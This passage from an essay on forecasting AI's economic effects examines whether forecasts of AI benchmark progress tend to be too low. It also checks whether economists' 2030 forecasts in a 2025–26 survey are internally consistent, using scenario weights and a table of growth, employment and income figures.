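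Surprising failures also attract more attention than accurate forecasts, which adds to the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has consistently surprised experts for more than a decade. Its examples include MATH, MMLU and the sudden rise in FrontierMath scores. It also describes a benchmark on which the best score rose only from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024, leading many people to expect years of slow progress. Because these examples were all surprises, they show that large underpredictions happen but not how common they are.

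Contests that publish every result are better evidence than the famous forecasting failures. In Steinhardt's first contest and AI Digest's survey, forecasts of AI progress were too low more often than too high, but the imbalance was smaller than those failures suggest.

### Checking economic forecasts for consistency

Economists can test some forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, by checking whether a person's answers are consistent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 about the American economy.

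The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. They predicted economic growth in each scenario and also gave an overall forecast that accounted for all their uncertainty.

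For someone forecasting the mean, the overall forecast must equal the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. With the economists' median answers for yearly growth from 2025 to 2030, this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 per cent.

The economists' overall median forecast was 2.5 per cent, almost exactly what their answers about the scenarios imply. Its closeness to the recent growth rate of 2.4 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to take AI seriously.

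The same calculation works less well for some of their other forecasts.

| Forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Labour productivity growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, % | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| AI's share of electricity use, % | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
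| Unemployment, % | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Unemployment at ages 20 to 24, % | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Labour's share of output, % | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Median household income, dollars | 83,046 | 85,000 | 87,000 | 84,526 | 83,967 |

In every row except GDP growth, the overall forecast is closer to the slow scenario than the weighted average is. The difference is clearest for labour productivity, where the economists' overall forecast of 2.0 per cent equals their forecast for the slow scenario, even though they gave faster progress a 61 per cent chance. This suggests that they gave the faster scenarios too little weight in their overall forecasts.

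The evidence is weak, because medians don't have to obey the weighted-average rule. The probabilities are averages across all the economists, while each forecast is the median economist's answer, which may come from a different person each time. A few very high outcomes can also raise a weighted average without raising the median much, which may explain part of the difference for work hours. Most of the other differences are small enough to come from people giving round numbers.

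The close agreement for GDP growth is also less impressive than it seems, because some of it may come from Karger and colleagues' checks for contradictions. They invited people to revise their answers and removed some forecasts that people did not correct, though they report that this made little difference to the group results.

A stricter test uses the uncertainty in each person's forecast. For example, someone who thinks a scenario is fairly likely, and that growth in it could vary widely, can't consistently be almost certain about growth overall. Between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' answers failed this test, depending on the question and the date. Some may have failed because the bell-shaped and similar curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to the answers didn't match what people believed.

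Forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong, because the economists might have underestimated the chance of rapid progress or how much it would raise growth. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they expected modest effects because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. Forecasters of benchmark scores don't have these reasons for a low prior. But Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's prominent display of past economic data may have kept the forecasts too close to history.

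Underestimating AI progress would have only a small effect on these growth forecasts. If the economists had doubled the chance of the rapid scenario to 28 per cent and taken the extra 14 points from the slow one, the weighted average would have risen by 0.18 percentage points, to 2.65 per cent. They also disagreed about growth in 2030 much more because of what they thought AI would do to the economy than because of how fast they thought AI would improve. The low benchmark forecasts therefore give little reason to think that the economists' growth forecast is too low. Whether it is too low depends mainly on whether growth in the rapid scenario would really be only 3.3 per cent.
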